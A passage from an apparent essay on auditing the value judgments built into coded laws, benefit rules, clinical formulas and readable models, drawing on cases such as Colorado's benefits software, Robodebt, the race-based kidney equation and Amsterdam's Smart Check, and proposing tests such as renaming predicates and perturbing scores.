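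The builders usually obtained their rules by interviewing a specialist, and they spoke of "extracting" knowledge, as if it were already fully formed in the specialist's head. As Provo explains, Forsythe objected that this description leaves out how the builders selected and interpreted what they heard. She also noticed that they preferred textbook knowledge to what people know from practice. Choosing one specialist's account over another's determines whose view of reality the system contains, but the finished rules don't record that choice.

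She later helped build a system that explained migraine to patients. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) reports that the team began by assuming patients would know little about their condition and would mainly want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the drugs used to treat it. Neurologists confirmed both assumptions, so the team planned a conventional tutoring program.

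Before settling the design, the team observed 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches, with their doctors, and interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic. Both assumptions were wrong. The patients knew a great deal about their own condition from experience, but this was different from the general knowledge doctors learn in training. Their most urgent question was whether they had a brain tumour or had suffered a stroke, and they often didn't ask their doctors about it. How migraine drugs work was among their least urgent questions. The team therefore had the system address the fear of a fatal illness for every user.

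If the team had skipped this fieldwork and entered "migraine patients know little about their condition" as a fact, an auditor who asked neurologists about the entry would have heard that it was correct. The patients' fear of a tumour would have been missing from the knowledge base, so the auditor could not have checked it. Buchanan and colleagues found both problems by listening to the people the system was for, which took 70 hours of observation and 12.5 hours of recorded interviews for a single illness.

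## Audits of coded laws, benefit rules and clinical formulas

A coded law should be easier to audit than a collection of common-sense facts, because auditors can compare it with an official text. Programmers long assumed that they could translate a law into code almost literally. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers now question this assumption. One way to test it is to give several people the same law and compare the programs they write.

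### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers, working separately, to turn a simple law, the speed limit, into code that issues tickets. The programmers all received the same speed readings, recorded by a sensor in a car during an hour-long commute, and the speed limits along the route. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

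The instructions explain some of this range. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers wanted to compare the letter of the law with its intent. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that programs that followed the letter tended to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. Another group of programmers worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

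The speed limit doesn't define how many offences a driver commits by staying above it. Suppose a car exceeds the limit for one minute and a sensor takes a reading every second. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets, while one that treats consecutive readings as a single offence issues one. Police officers with speed guns rarely face this question, because they don't measure a car continuously.

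Each program is easy to read, but someone who read only the first would probably think the line that starts a new ticket for each reading is a technical detail. It looks like a decision about punishment only when compared with a program that handles the readings differently. The researchers could see this within weeks because they had commissioned many versions of the same program, whereas a police department would normally have only one.

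The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small violations, as most officers do. The data gave them a reason to, since hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed. The Oxford Uehiro Centre distinguishes a program that gets the facts wrong from one that gets them right but leaves no room for discretion. Legislators may have accepted strict speeding laws partly because they expected the police to miss or ignore most violations. A program can include a tolerance of 5 miles per hour, but somebody has to choose that number in advance, without knowing the drivers or circumstances.

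### Three coders and a copyright law

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) measured how similarly people with legal training code the same law. Three research assistants, who had already worked together on a larger coding project, spent up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks translating parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code.

They used a language called Turnip, in which a rule can have exceptions. A simplified example is

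`r: copies_without_permission => infringes`

`s: fair_dealing => not infringes`

`s > r`

The last line gives the exception priority when both rules apply.

In the first week, the coders worked without contact on four exceptions to copyright. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours to agree on names for the main terms, and then separately coded three other sections. Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two coders as

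$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of shared items}}{\text{average number of items per coder}},$$

once for the terms and once for the complete rules. They then tidied the files, for example by standardising tenses and removing words such as "the", and measured again.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
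| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

The low figures exaggerate the legal disagreement. The comparison works on text, so it counts two names for the same idea as different terms, and "if A or B, then C" as different from two rules with the same effect. The improved agreement on terms is also unsurprising, since the coders had just agreed on many of the names. The experiment had three participants and used different sections each week, so it can't give a general rate of agreement. But even with a shared vocabulary and tidied files, fewer than half of the rules matched, and some of the differences affected the meaning.

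One of these involved the word "shall". The Act permits fair dealing with a work for research or study, and lists five matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third left out the obligation marker, so the rule in effect says that anyone deciding whether a use is fair considers these matters. Read strictly, it lets a program infer that a person has considered the effect on the author's sales merely because she is making the decision.

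Witt and colleagues don't discuss another difference. Only one of the three versions of the rule that they print mentions how much of the work someone copied, which is one of the five matters. The other two coders may have covered it in a separate rule. If they didn't, their programs would give no weight to whether a student had copied one page or the whole book, and a reader without the Act at hand couldn't tell from the rules that anything was missing.

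The coders handled vague terms better. When they reached a phrase such as "sufficient acknowledgment", they put an asterisk in the term's description to show that a person had to interpret it. Witt and colleagues also suggest names like `potentialCopyrightInfringement`, which make it clear that the question of infringement is still open. Both practices take almost no effort and could also work in an ethical rule learner. A predicate called `potential_harm`, with a note about who decides, would show much more clearly than `harm` that a person still has to make the judgment.

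Agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right. The language-model graders also agreed with each other, but on a reading that the experts didn't share. Under Australia's constitution, only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they don't give advice before a dispute arises. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although a court had considered the two separately in 1990. If all three coders had done this, their similarity score would have been higher even though their programs would have followed the law less closely.

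### Making "undue hardship" computable

The usual recommendation for avoiding such mistakes is to have lawyers and programmers work together. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 teams in the United States. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a website that tells people whether bankruptcy can cancel their debts.

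The statute they received mentions three kinds of debt: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, child support and other family payments, and money received for education. Bankruptcy does not cancel the first two, and it can cancel educational debt only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so scholars would expect this part of the statute to be easy to code.

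Only two of the 15 websites applied the law correctly, one from each type of team. Some told users who owed child support that they were ineligible and never asked about their student loans. Several teams of computer scientists thought the law let people escape a fraud debt by enrolling in a course. One pair noted that this "doesn't seem right" but decided it was what the text meant.

"Undue hardship" is a thick term, and the teams dealt with it in several ways.

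| What the website did | Computer scientists only (9) | With a law student (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the exception, so no educational debt could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Asked users whether they faced "undue hardship" | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter and more precise | 0 | 5 |
| Referred users to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The law students knew that judges disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most federal circuits ask whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, whether this will last, and whether she has made a good-faith effort to repay. Two circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. The students believed that a computer needs sharp boundaries, and the ones they chose were harsher than the law. Many replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty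 line, which Escher and colleagues put at $30,000 for a household of four. A family of four living on $32,000 would fail that test, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above the poverty line. Another website asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, whereas judges have also allowed debtors some small pleasure such as a television or a pet.

The students understood the law but made it stricter because a strict rule was easier to code, so this was not an ordinary programming mistake. The stricter rule is also easier to read than the original, and someone who values transparency might well prefer it, even though it denies relief to people a judge would have helped.

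The programs were short and the participants were free to read them, but they didn't recognise the errors. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In one team, the law student noticed that the website skipped a question, and the programmer replied that the problem must be in the written outline they were both using. They submitted the website without fixing it. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 were willing to let court clerks use their software to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were.

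The two successful teams had better discussions. In one, a pair of computer scientists, one partner doubted the other's interpretation and looked up the statute. In the other, a mixed team, the law student asked how the code worked and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code.

The participants were students who had only a few hours, so the failure rate probably doesn't apply to an experienced software company. Escher and colleagues think their setting resembles small nonprofit projects and weekend coding events. But large organisations also face pressure to replace a vague standard with a number, and more time alone would not remove it.

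### Language models as legal coders

Coding law by hand is slow, perhaps four or five pages a day for a skilled coder, so agencies have a strong incentive to use language models. The commercial policy checkers described earlier already depend on them. In 2025 Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested whether language models could turn American rules on food aid and health insurance into code. The models did better with detailed instructions and simple policies, and the team concluded that people still had to check the results.

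Language models have improved much since then, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with a rule about income limits. It is less clear what would count as improvement for a rule about "undue hardship". If a model replaced that phrase with the poverty line, its code would still pass a test that checks only whether the program runs.

Some agencies may not work from the written rules at all. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) mentions a state agency that claimed its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If that is accurate, the official rules are still readable, but nobody has written down the version the system applies, so an auditor would have to reconstruct it from decisions about individual applicants.

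In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) develop a method for coding law that starts from fragments of the legal text. They observe that the steps from text to rules implicitly explain the coded fragment. If the coder, whether a person or a language model, recorded those steps, a reader could check each condition against the words it came from. The reader would easily see, for example, that the coder had replaced "undue hardship" with a poverty-line test.

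### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

Colorado has used the same software since 2004 to decide who is eligible for food aid, health insurance and other benefits. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the software by April 2007. One rule denied health coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied food aid to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law.

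The system also asked applicants for food aid whether they were "beggars", a word that Escher and colleagues say appears in no relevant law or administrative guidance. Coding a law can thus add a category the law doesn't contain, along with whatever attitude the word expresses. Applicants could at least see this question on the screen, but they could not see an unauthorised income limit, and anyone it excluded would see only the refusal.

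Eligibility rules of this kind are about as readable as a program can be, since each one lists conditions and a result. But readability is of little use to people who can't see the code. Citron mainly objected that programmers alter rules in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. Escher and colleagues add that many such systems are proprietary, and that people often don't know what the law entitles them to. In Colorado, no published study described the scale of the problem for between three and four years, and families went without benefits in the meantime.

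Most of these changes were probably not deliberate. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefit systems mainly to mistakes and inattention. Such rules are harder to find by asking the builders about their values, because nobody remembers choosing, for example, to exclude cancer patients.

Correcting the software has been slow and expensive. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that in 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food aid, and that a moderately complex application could require a county worker to go through 80 screens. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) was still describing computer errors, such as outdated financial information and wrong reply deadlines. The center's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) reports that the state had spent at least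 $315 million on its current contractor by mid-2025. Some of these errors had nothing to do with how the law was coded, but an agency that struggles to keep its data current is unlikely to review hundreds of rules line by line.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme went wrong because of one simple rule. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the government divided their annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed and on benefits. Averaging gives her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned money while claiming benefits, and the system sends her a demand for repayment. Witt and colleagues report that the scheme raised hundreds of thousands of false debts and led to a settlement worth more than $1.8 billion.

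Anyone who had seen the averaging rule could have found this problem by hand. The scheme also placed the burden of proof on the accused, who had to find old payslips to show that the average was wrong. Later assessments cited by Escher and colleagues linked the scheme's design to officials' wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money. If those assessments are right, a government reviewer might have understood the rule and still approved it.

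### A multiplier for race

The equations that doctors use to estimate kidney function were always public, in medical journals and online calculators. For more than two decades, the standard American ones included a multiplier for patients identified as Black.

Healthy kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a high level suggests that they are filtering poorly. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation that estimates the filtration rate from creatinine and other information about the patient. At the same level of creatinine, Black participants in their data had a higher measured rate on average. The researchers suggested greater average muscle mass as a reason, and the equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 18%. A 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, reduced this to 15.9%. For a man whose creatinine level $S$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre,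 it is

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159\ \text{[if Black]}.$$

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 has an estimated rate of 18.6 without the multiplier and 21.5 with it. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when the rate falls to 20. This man could start immediately unless his records described him as Black, in which case he would have to wait until his creatinine level rose to just over 3.8.

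Everyone who used the equation could see the multiplier, and many laboratories printed two results, one of them for African Americans. The equation also visibly treated race as a yes-or-no fact, but it didn't specify who counts as Black or what to do for a patient with one Black parent. In practice, a clerk, a doctor or the patient decided, much as annotators decide whether a concept label applies.

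Some doctors objected early, and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, stopped using the multiplier in 2017. Medical students and doctors elsewhere campaigned against it, particularly in 2020. That year the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended a new equation without race in September 2021. By then the multiplier had been openly published for 22 years, but it took a long time for enough influential people to regard it as a judgment that needed defending rather than a measurement.

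The replacement also involved a judgment. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates with measured filtration rates. The table gives the median errors, in the same units as the estimates above.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
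| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

An estimate that is too high can delay a referral or a transplant, and one that is too low can lead doctors to reduce a drug dose or reject a potential kidney donor. The 2021 equation makes the errors for the two groups similar in size but opposite in direction. This seems a reasonable choice, and it would give the man in the example a rate of 19.7 whatever his race, which qualifies him for waiting time. But someone had to decide which errors were more acceptable, and that decision is harder to see in the new formula than the multiplier was in the old one. The task force also encouraged wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, which makes the estimates more accurate and the choice less important.

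Because the old formula was explicit, hospitals could recalculate past results and work out who had lost waiting time. From January 2023, the American transplant network required them to do so. By March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for additional waiting time, about two years on average.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to find the value judgments in its welfare software before using it widely. The software, a model called Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for officials to investigate. The city gave extensive access to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, who published an account of the project in 2025.

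Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, this kind of model gives each feature of an application its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{15} f_j(x_j),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the application is worth investigating. A reader can look at one curve at a time, for instance to see how the score changes with the number of addresses the city has on file for an applicant. The 15 features included assets and earlier benefit claims, and the city deliberately left out nationality and gender.

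The model learned what was "worth investigating" from about 3,400 earlier investigations. That category includes both people who forgot a bank statement and people who lied, and it depends on whom past investigators chose to look at and what they looked for. None of the 15 curves would show that investigators had been quicker to suspect one group than another.

When the city tested the first version, it found that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The model did not use nationality as a feature, so it had no nationality curve that could have shown this. Other features, perhaps the number of addresses, can partly indicate nationality. The testers found the bias by comparing wrongful flags across groups. This method works equally well on an opaque model, and it requires data on the characteristics the model leaves out.

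The developers then gave different weights to the training examples, which largely removed the difference on past data. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on real applications for about three months. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. That November, the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project.

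This audit was much faster than those of Colorado's software and the kidney equation. City staff found the first bias before the model affected anyone and the second within months, in large part because of the decision to test for bias in advance and to treat the pilot as a test the model could fail. The readable curves may have helped the developers understand the model, but they didn't reveal either bias.

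The city's Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, opposed using an algorithm to pick out suspicious applicants at all, so adjusting the model's weights could not resolve its objection. The value judgment it objected to was in the project's purpose, and its members could identify it without reading the model.

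## What readers can find in a readable model, and tests that expose supplied judgments

Amsterdam's testers could read all 15 curves of their welfare model, but they found its biases by comparing outcomes. Controlled experiments also suggest that seeing how a model works helps people predict its outputs much more than it helps them find what is wrong with it.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

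Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The simpler of their two models was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

Some participants saw this formula and others saw only its predictions. Other groups were given a model with eight features that made the same rounded predictions as the formula for ordinary flats. Again, some saw the model's workings and others did not.

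People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment, going by the reported test statistics. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature version did, even though they would have done better on ordinary flats by copying them.

Seeing the model's workings also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at $1,516,000. Participants who could see how the model worked corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a third of a standard deviation in the second and fourth. There was no difference in the third, perhaps because participants had written down their own estimates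 before they saw the model. In the fourth, a message pointing out the flat's unusual layout removed the gap. The researchers think the visible numbers distracted people from the flat itself. A nurse who checks a patient's three duty scores might likewise overlook something unusual about the patient.

The best format for showing a model depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a simplified version of a neural network and had them use it to predict the network's output for wines or mushrooms. Weights helped most with the wines, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the features combined in less linear ways. People also found rules harder to apply from memory than while looking at them.

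People who can state a model's rule can't always use it to predict the model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict the output of an AI that classified time series. In the group whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people could state the AI's rule, but only eight of them predicted its output correctly at least 80% of the time. So an auditor who can explain a rule may still misjudge its result for a particular person.

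### Correcting a model's concepts

People can read and change the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". The model was right about 80% of the items.

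| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the model's concepts helped people little more than seeing its answer alone, and none of the overall differences between the three kinds of help was statistically significant. One encouraging result came from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw its concepts classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

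About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, but made no difference for the emails. The people who made corrections may simply be more careful. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts in the sparrow task but only 22% in the email task, where it is less obvious whether a concept applies. Judging whether "neglect" or "manipulation" applies is probably more like judging "time pressure" in an email than seeing whether a sparrow has a striped chest.

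*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested 104 lay people on a Blackjack task. According to Bogani and colleagues, it found some evidence that correcting concepts helps when the model is inaccurate, but it had only 13 people in each group.

### Noticing an unfair feature

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice a feature they would object to, which none of these other studies did. The study involved 350 people and a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay small loans on time. The researchers had altered the training data to bias the model against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, while another instead used the applicant's university and counted women's colleges against applicants.

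Some participants saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and others saw only the prediction. The table gives the effect of adding the chart.

| Effect of the chart | Model that used gender | Model that used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness | 0.89 points lower | No significant change |
| Share of women whom participants approved | 13 percentage points lower | 7 percentage points lower |

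Participants noticed the bias when the chart listed "gender" but not when it listed "university". In both cases, those who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped participants rationalise the model's predictions. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

The researchers then told participants that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had the chart, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points and raised approvals of women by 10 percentage points. But this only offset the chart's earlier effect, so their decisions were no more equal than those of people who had received neither the chart nor the facts.

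### McDermott's warning and the renaming test

The model used both "gender" and "university" to disadvantage women, but only the word "gender" alerted participants. Programmers can mislead themselves with names too, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which criticised giving parts of a program names such as "UNDERSTAND". In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, McDermott writes that a programmer who does this is "merely begging the question", and should instead call the part "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. *Truly Part of You* quotes a related example, in which a program records happiness as a state of mind. If "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073", the entry "looks much more dubious".

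This advice can be turned into a test of whether a system's values are readable:

1. Replace the name of every predicate, concept and duty with an arbitrary label. Keep the numbers and logical words.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the original what the system favours and what it forbids.
3. Give them the supplied knowledge one piece at a time, for example the scoring instructions, then the labelled examples, and finally the names. Note when their answers become correct.

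If readers can identify the values only after they see the names, anyone who approved the original rule was relying on what the names suggested. The builders' name is probably misleading if the labelled examples lead readers to a different one.

The care-home rule about harm without consent would become

`g1(X) ← g2(X), g3(X), not g4(X)`

A reader can tell that `g4` creates an exemption, but not whether `g1` is a punishment or a reward, and a rule that fines cars for overstaying without a permit has the same form. A reader would learn more from the MedEthEx clauses, because even without names they show that a lead of 3 points on one duty settles the case whatever the scores on the other two. The rule therefore contains the priority, but the favoured duty is defined elsewhere.

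Rawshan and colleagues used part of this test in a preliminary study with 24 students. They replaced outcomes such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", so the students would have to rely on the explanation instead of what they already knew.

Any text fails this test. A criminal statute would also become unreadable if "murder" were replaced with "g7", but courts have spent centuries saying in public what counts as murder. The builders of an AI system have to supply something equivalent, and the third step shows whether they have.

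### Four tests of the supplied knowledge

To find judgments in the scores or code, have a second team work from the original descriptions of the same cases, without seeing the first team's work. Then apply the unchanged rule $r$ to both teams' scores, $s_i$ and $s'_i$, and calculate the share of the $n$ cases in which the verdict changes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r(s_i) \neq r(s'_i)].$$

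A high share means that the choice of scorer decides many cases. The share is more useful to know than how often the scores agree. In MedEthEx, for example, two scorers could disagree about the harm in every fully autonomous refusal without changing any recommendation.

A published study used this method to compare three copyright coders, though it compared rules rather than verdicts. Bogani and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. The standard labels for the bird photographs describe the species rather than the individual bird, so the researchers checked the labels by hand and used only photographs in which every concept was visible. For a concept such as "cruel", the second team should include people whose experience differs from the first team's, because people with the same training may make the same judgment without noticing.

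A simpler test is to move each score or threshold one step up and then one step down, keeping everything else fixed, and list the verdicts that change. Every threshold has some cases close to it, so a changed verdict is not in itself a fault. It reveals a hidden judgment if reasonable people could disagree by that one step, as they could about the cancer patient's autonomy. In Zhang and colleagues' study of model specifications, for example, the violation rate depended heavily on how many graders had to object. Automating this test is better than relying on readers, since Rawshan and colleagues' participants were worse at finding changes that would reverse a verdict than at predicting the verdict.

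Testers can also change the vocabulary. They can remove one predicate or concept, retrain the system, and compare its verdicts on old and new cases. They can then add one that critics consider missing, record it for every case, and retrain again. If two cases had identical descriptions before the addition and get different verdicts afterwards, the original vocabulary had forced the system to treat them alike, as it did with the reckless driver and the hospital driver.

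*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses the removal part of this test. Computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious, and the method retrains the model without them. But reviewers can only mark concepts that are on the list, so this doesn't help with missing concepts. A removed concept may also still influence predictions. The loan model with the university feature had no access to gender and still disadvantaged women, so testers should compare outcomes for different groups after each removal.

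The remaining test separates a concept from whatever usually accompanies it. The first step is to measure which features tend to occur together. In the loan data, university was strongly associated with gender (0.42 or more on a scale from 0 to 1), while no other categorical feature that participants saw had an association with gender above 0.08. The next step is to find or create inputs that have one feature without the other, and check which feature the model's score follows. In the hiring example, this would mean comparing equally experienced applicants with and without career breaks. A difference in their scores for "relevant experience" would expose the leakage. In the care home, a video of a resident crying in an undamaged room would show whether the network had confused distress with damage.

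Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this kind of probe on their price model. Flats with several bathrooms usually have several bedrooms too, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom flat of 350 square feet with three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,140,000, compared with $878,000 for an ordinary one-bedroom flat more than twice as large. The probe was easy to design because they could see how much the formula adds for each bathroom. The readable formula helped people who were deliberately looking for a weakness, even though it made the study's participants less likely to notice one.

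### Publishing goals and how builders translated them

These tests show where a judgment affects the results, but not why anyone made it. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) argue that the public needs the designers' reasons. From an explanation of one decision, an applicant might learn that a higher income would have got her the loan without learning why the lender should judge people by income at all.

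Under design publicity, an organisation discloses what its system is for, how the designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how they tested whether the system achieves it. Loi and colleagues give the example of face recognition used to prevent a terrorist attack at a stadium. If the designers simply maximise accuracy, they treat admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. A security expert could object to that, and others could object to the designers' definition of fairness or to the test photographs.

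Such disclosure would have helped with several of the systems described earlier. If the law students had been required to explain how they translated "undue hardship", they would have had to publicly defend their use of the poverty line. But designers can only disclose choices they know they made, and many of Colorado's incorrect benefit rules were probably accidents. Publishing the results of the tests above would help reveal such unintended choices. Ganapini (2021), in a summary of *Transparency as design publicity*, would also keep explanations of individual decisions as a way to check for errors. This seems right, since a patient denied cancer coverage because of an income limit could see from such an explanation that something was wrong.

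### Letting people contest what counts as relevant

Even when designers fully explain their reasons, they still decide what matters. Kuilman, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, argue that nobody can define in advance which considerations will be relevant. A definition general enough to cover every situation is too vague to implement, and the world and a system's users change. They propose letting people contest a system throughout its life, so that designers can learn from the objections what is relevant and update the system.

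An ordinary appeals process may not allow this. A benefits claimant can usually argue that the agency has the wrong figure for her income, but she may have no way to argue that it should also consider the cost of caring for a disabled child, because the form has no field for it. To contest which facts are relevant, she needs someone with the authority to add that field and reconsider earlier cases. The migraine patients described earlier supplied this kind of information when they told researchers they feared a brain tumour.

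However, contesting a system takes effort and often comes after the harm. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, changing a concept took very little work and the most accurate participants earned a bonus, yet about a third of those who could make changes never did. People who are ill or in debt have less time to object to a missing predicate. An organisation that waits for complaints will hear mostly from people with the knowledge and energy to complain, so it should also ask people who don't.

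### Whose values guide the tests?

Testers also rely on their own values when they decide which predicates to add, which concepts to probe and which differences between groups to measure. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by comparing approval rates for women and men. They acknowledge that other definitions of fairness exist, that no model can satisfy all of them at once, and that some researchers consider the one they used insufficient. Someone who thinks a lender should care only about accuracy could accept all their figures and still deny that the model was unfair.

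This objection is correct about the choice of tests and what people should conclude from them, but it is weaker against the results. People with opposing views can agree that a recommendation changes when an autonomy score goes from 1 to 2, even if they disagree about whether it should. Some tests also leave little to the testers' discretion, because a program can change every score by one step and remove every predicate in turn without anyone deciding which ones look suspicious.

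Adding predicates and designing probes require someone to imagine what might be missing. A company could let critics of its system choose some of the predicates and probes, and publish who chose each one. That would make the testers' values easier to challenge, but it wouldn't help with an assumption that everyone involved shares, such as the neurologists' belief that migraine patients knew little about their condition.
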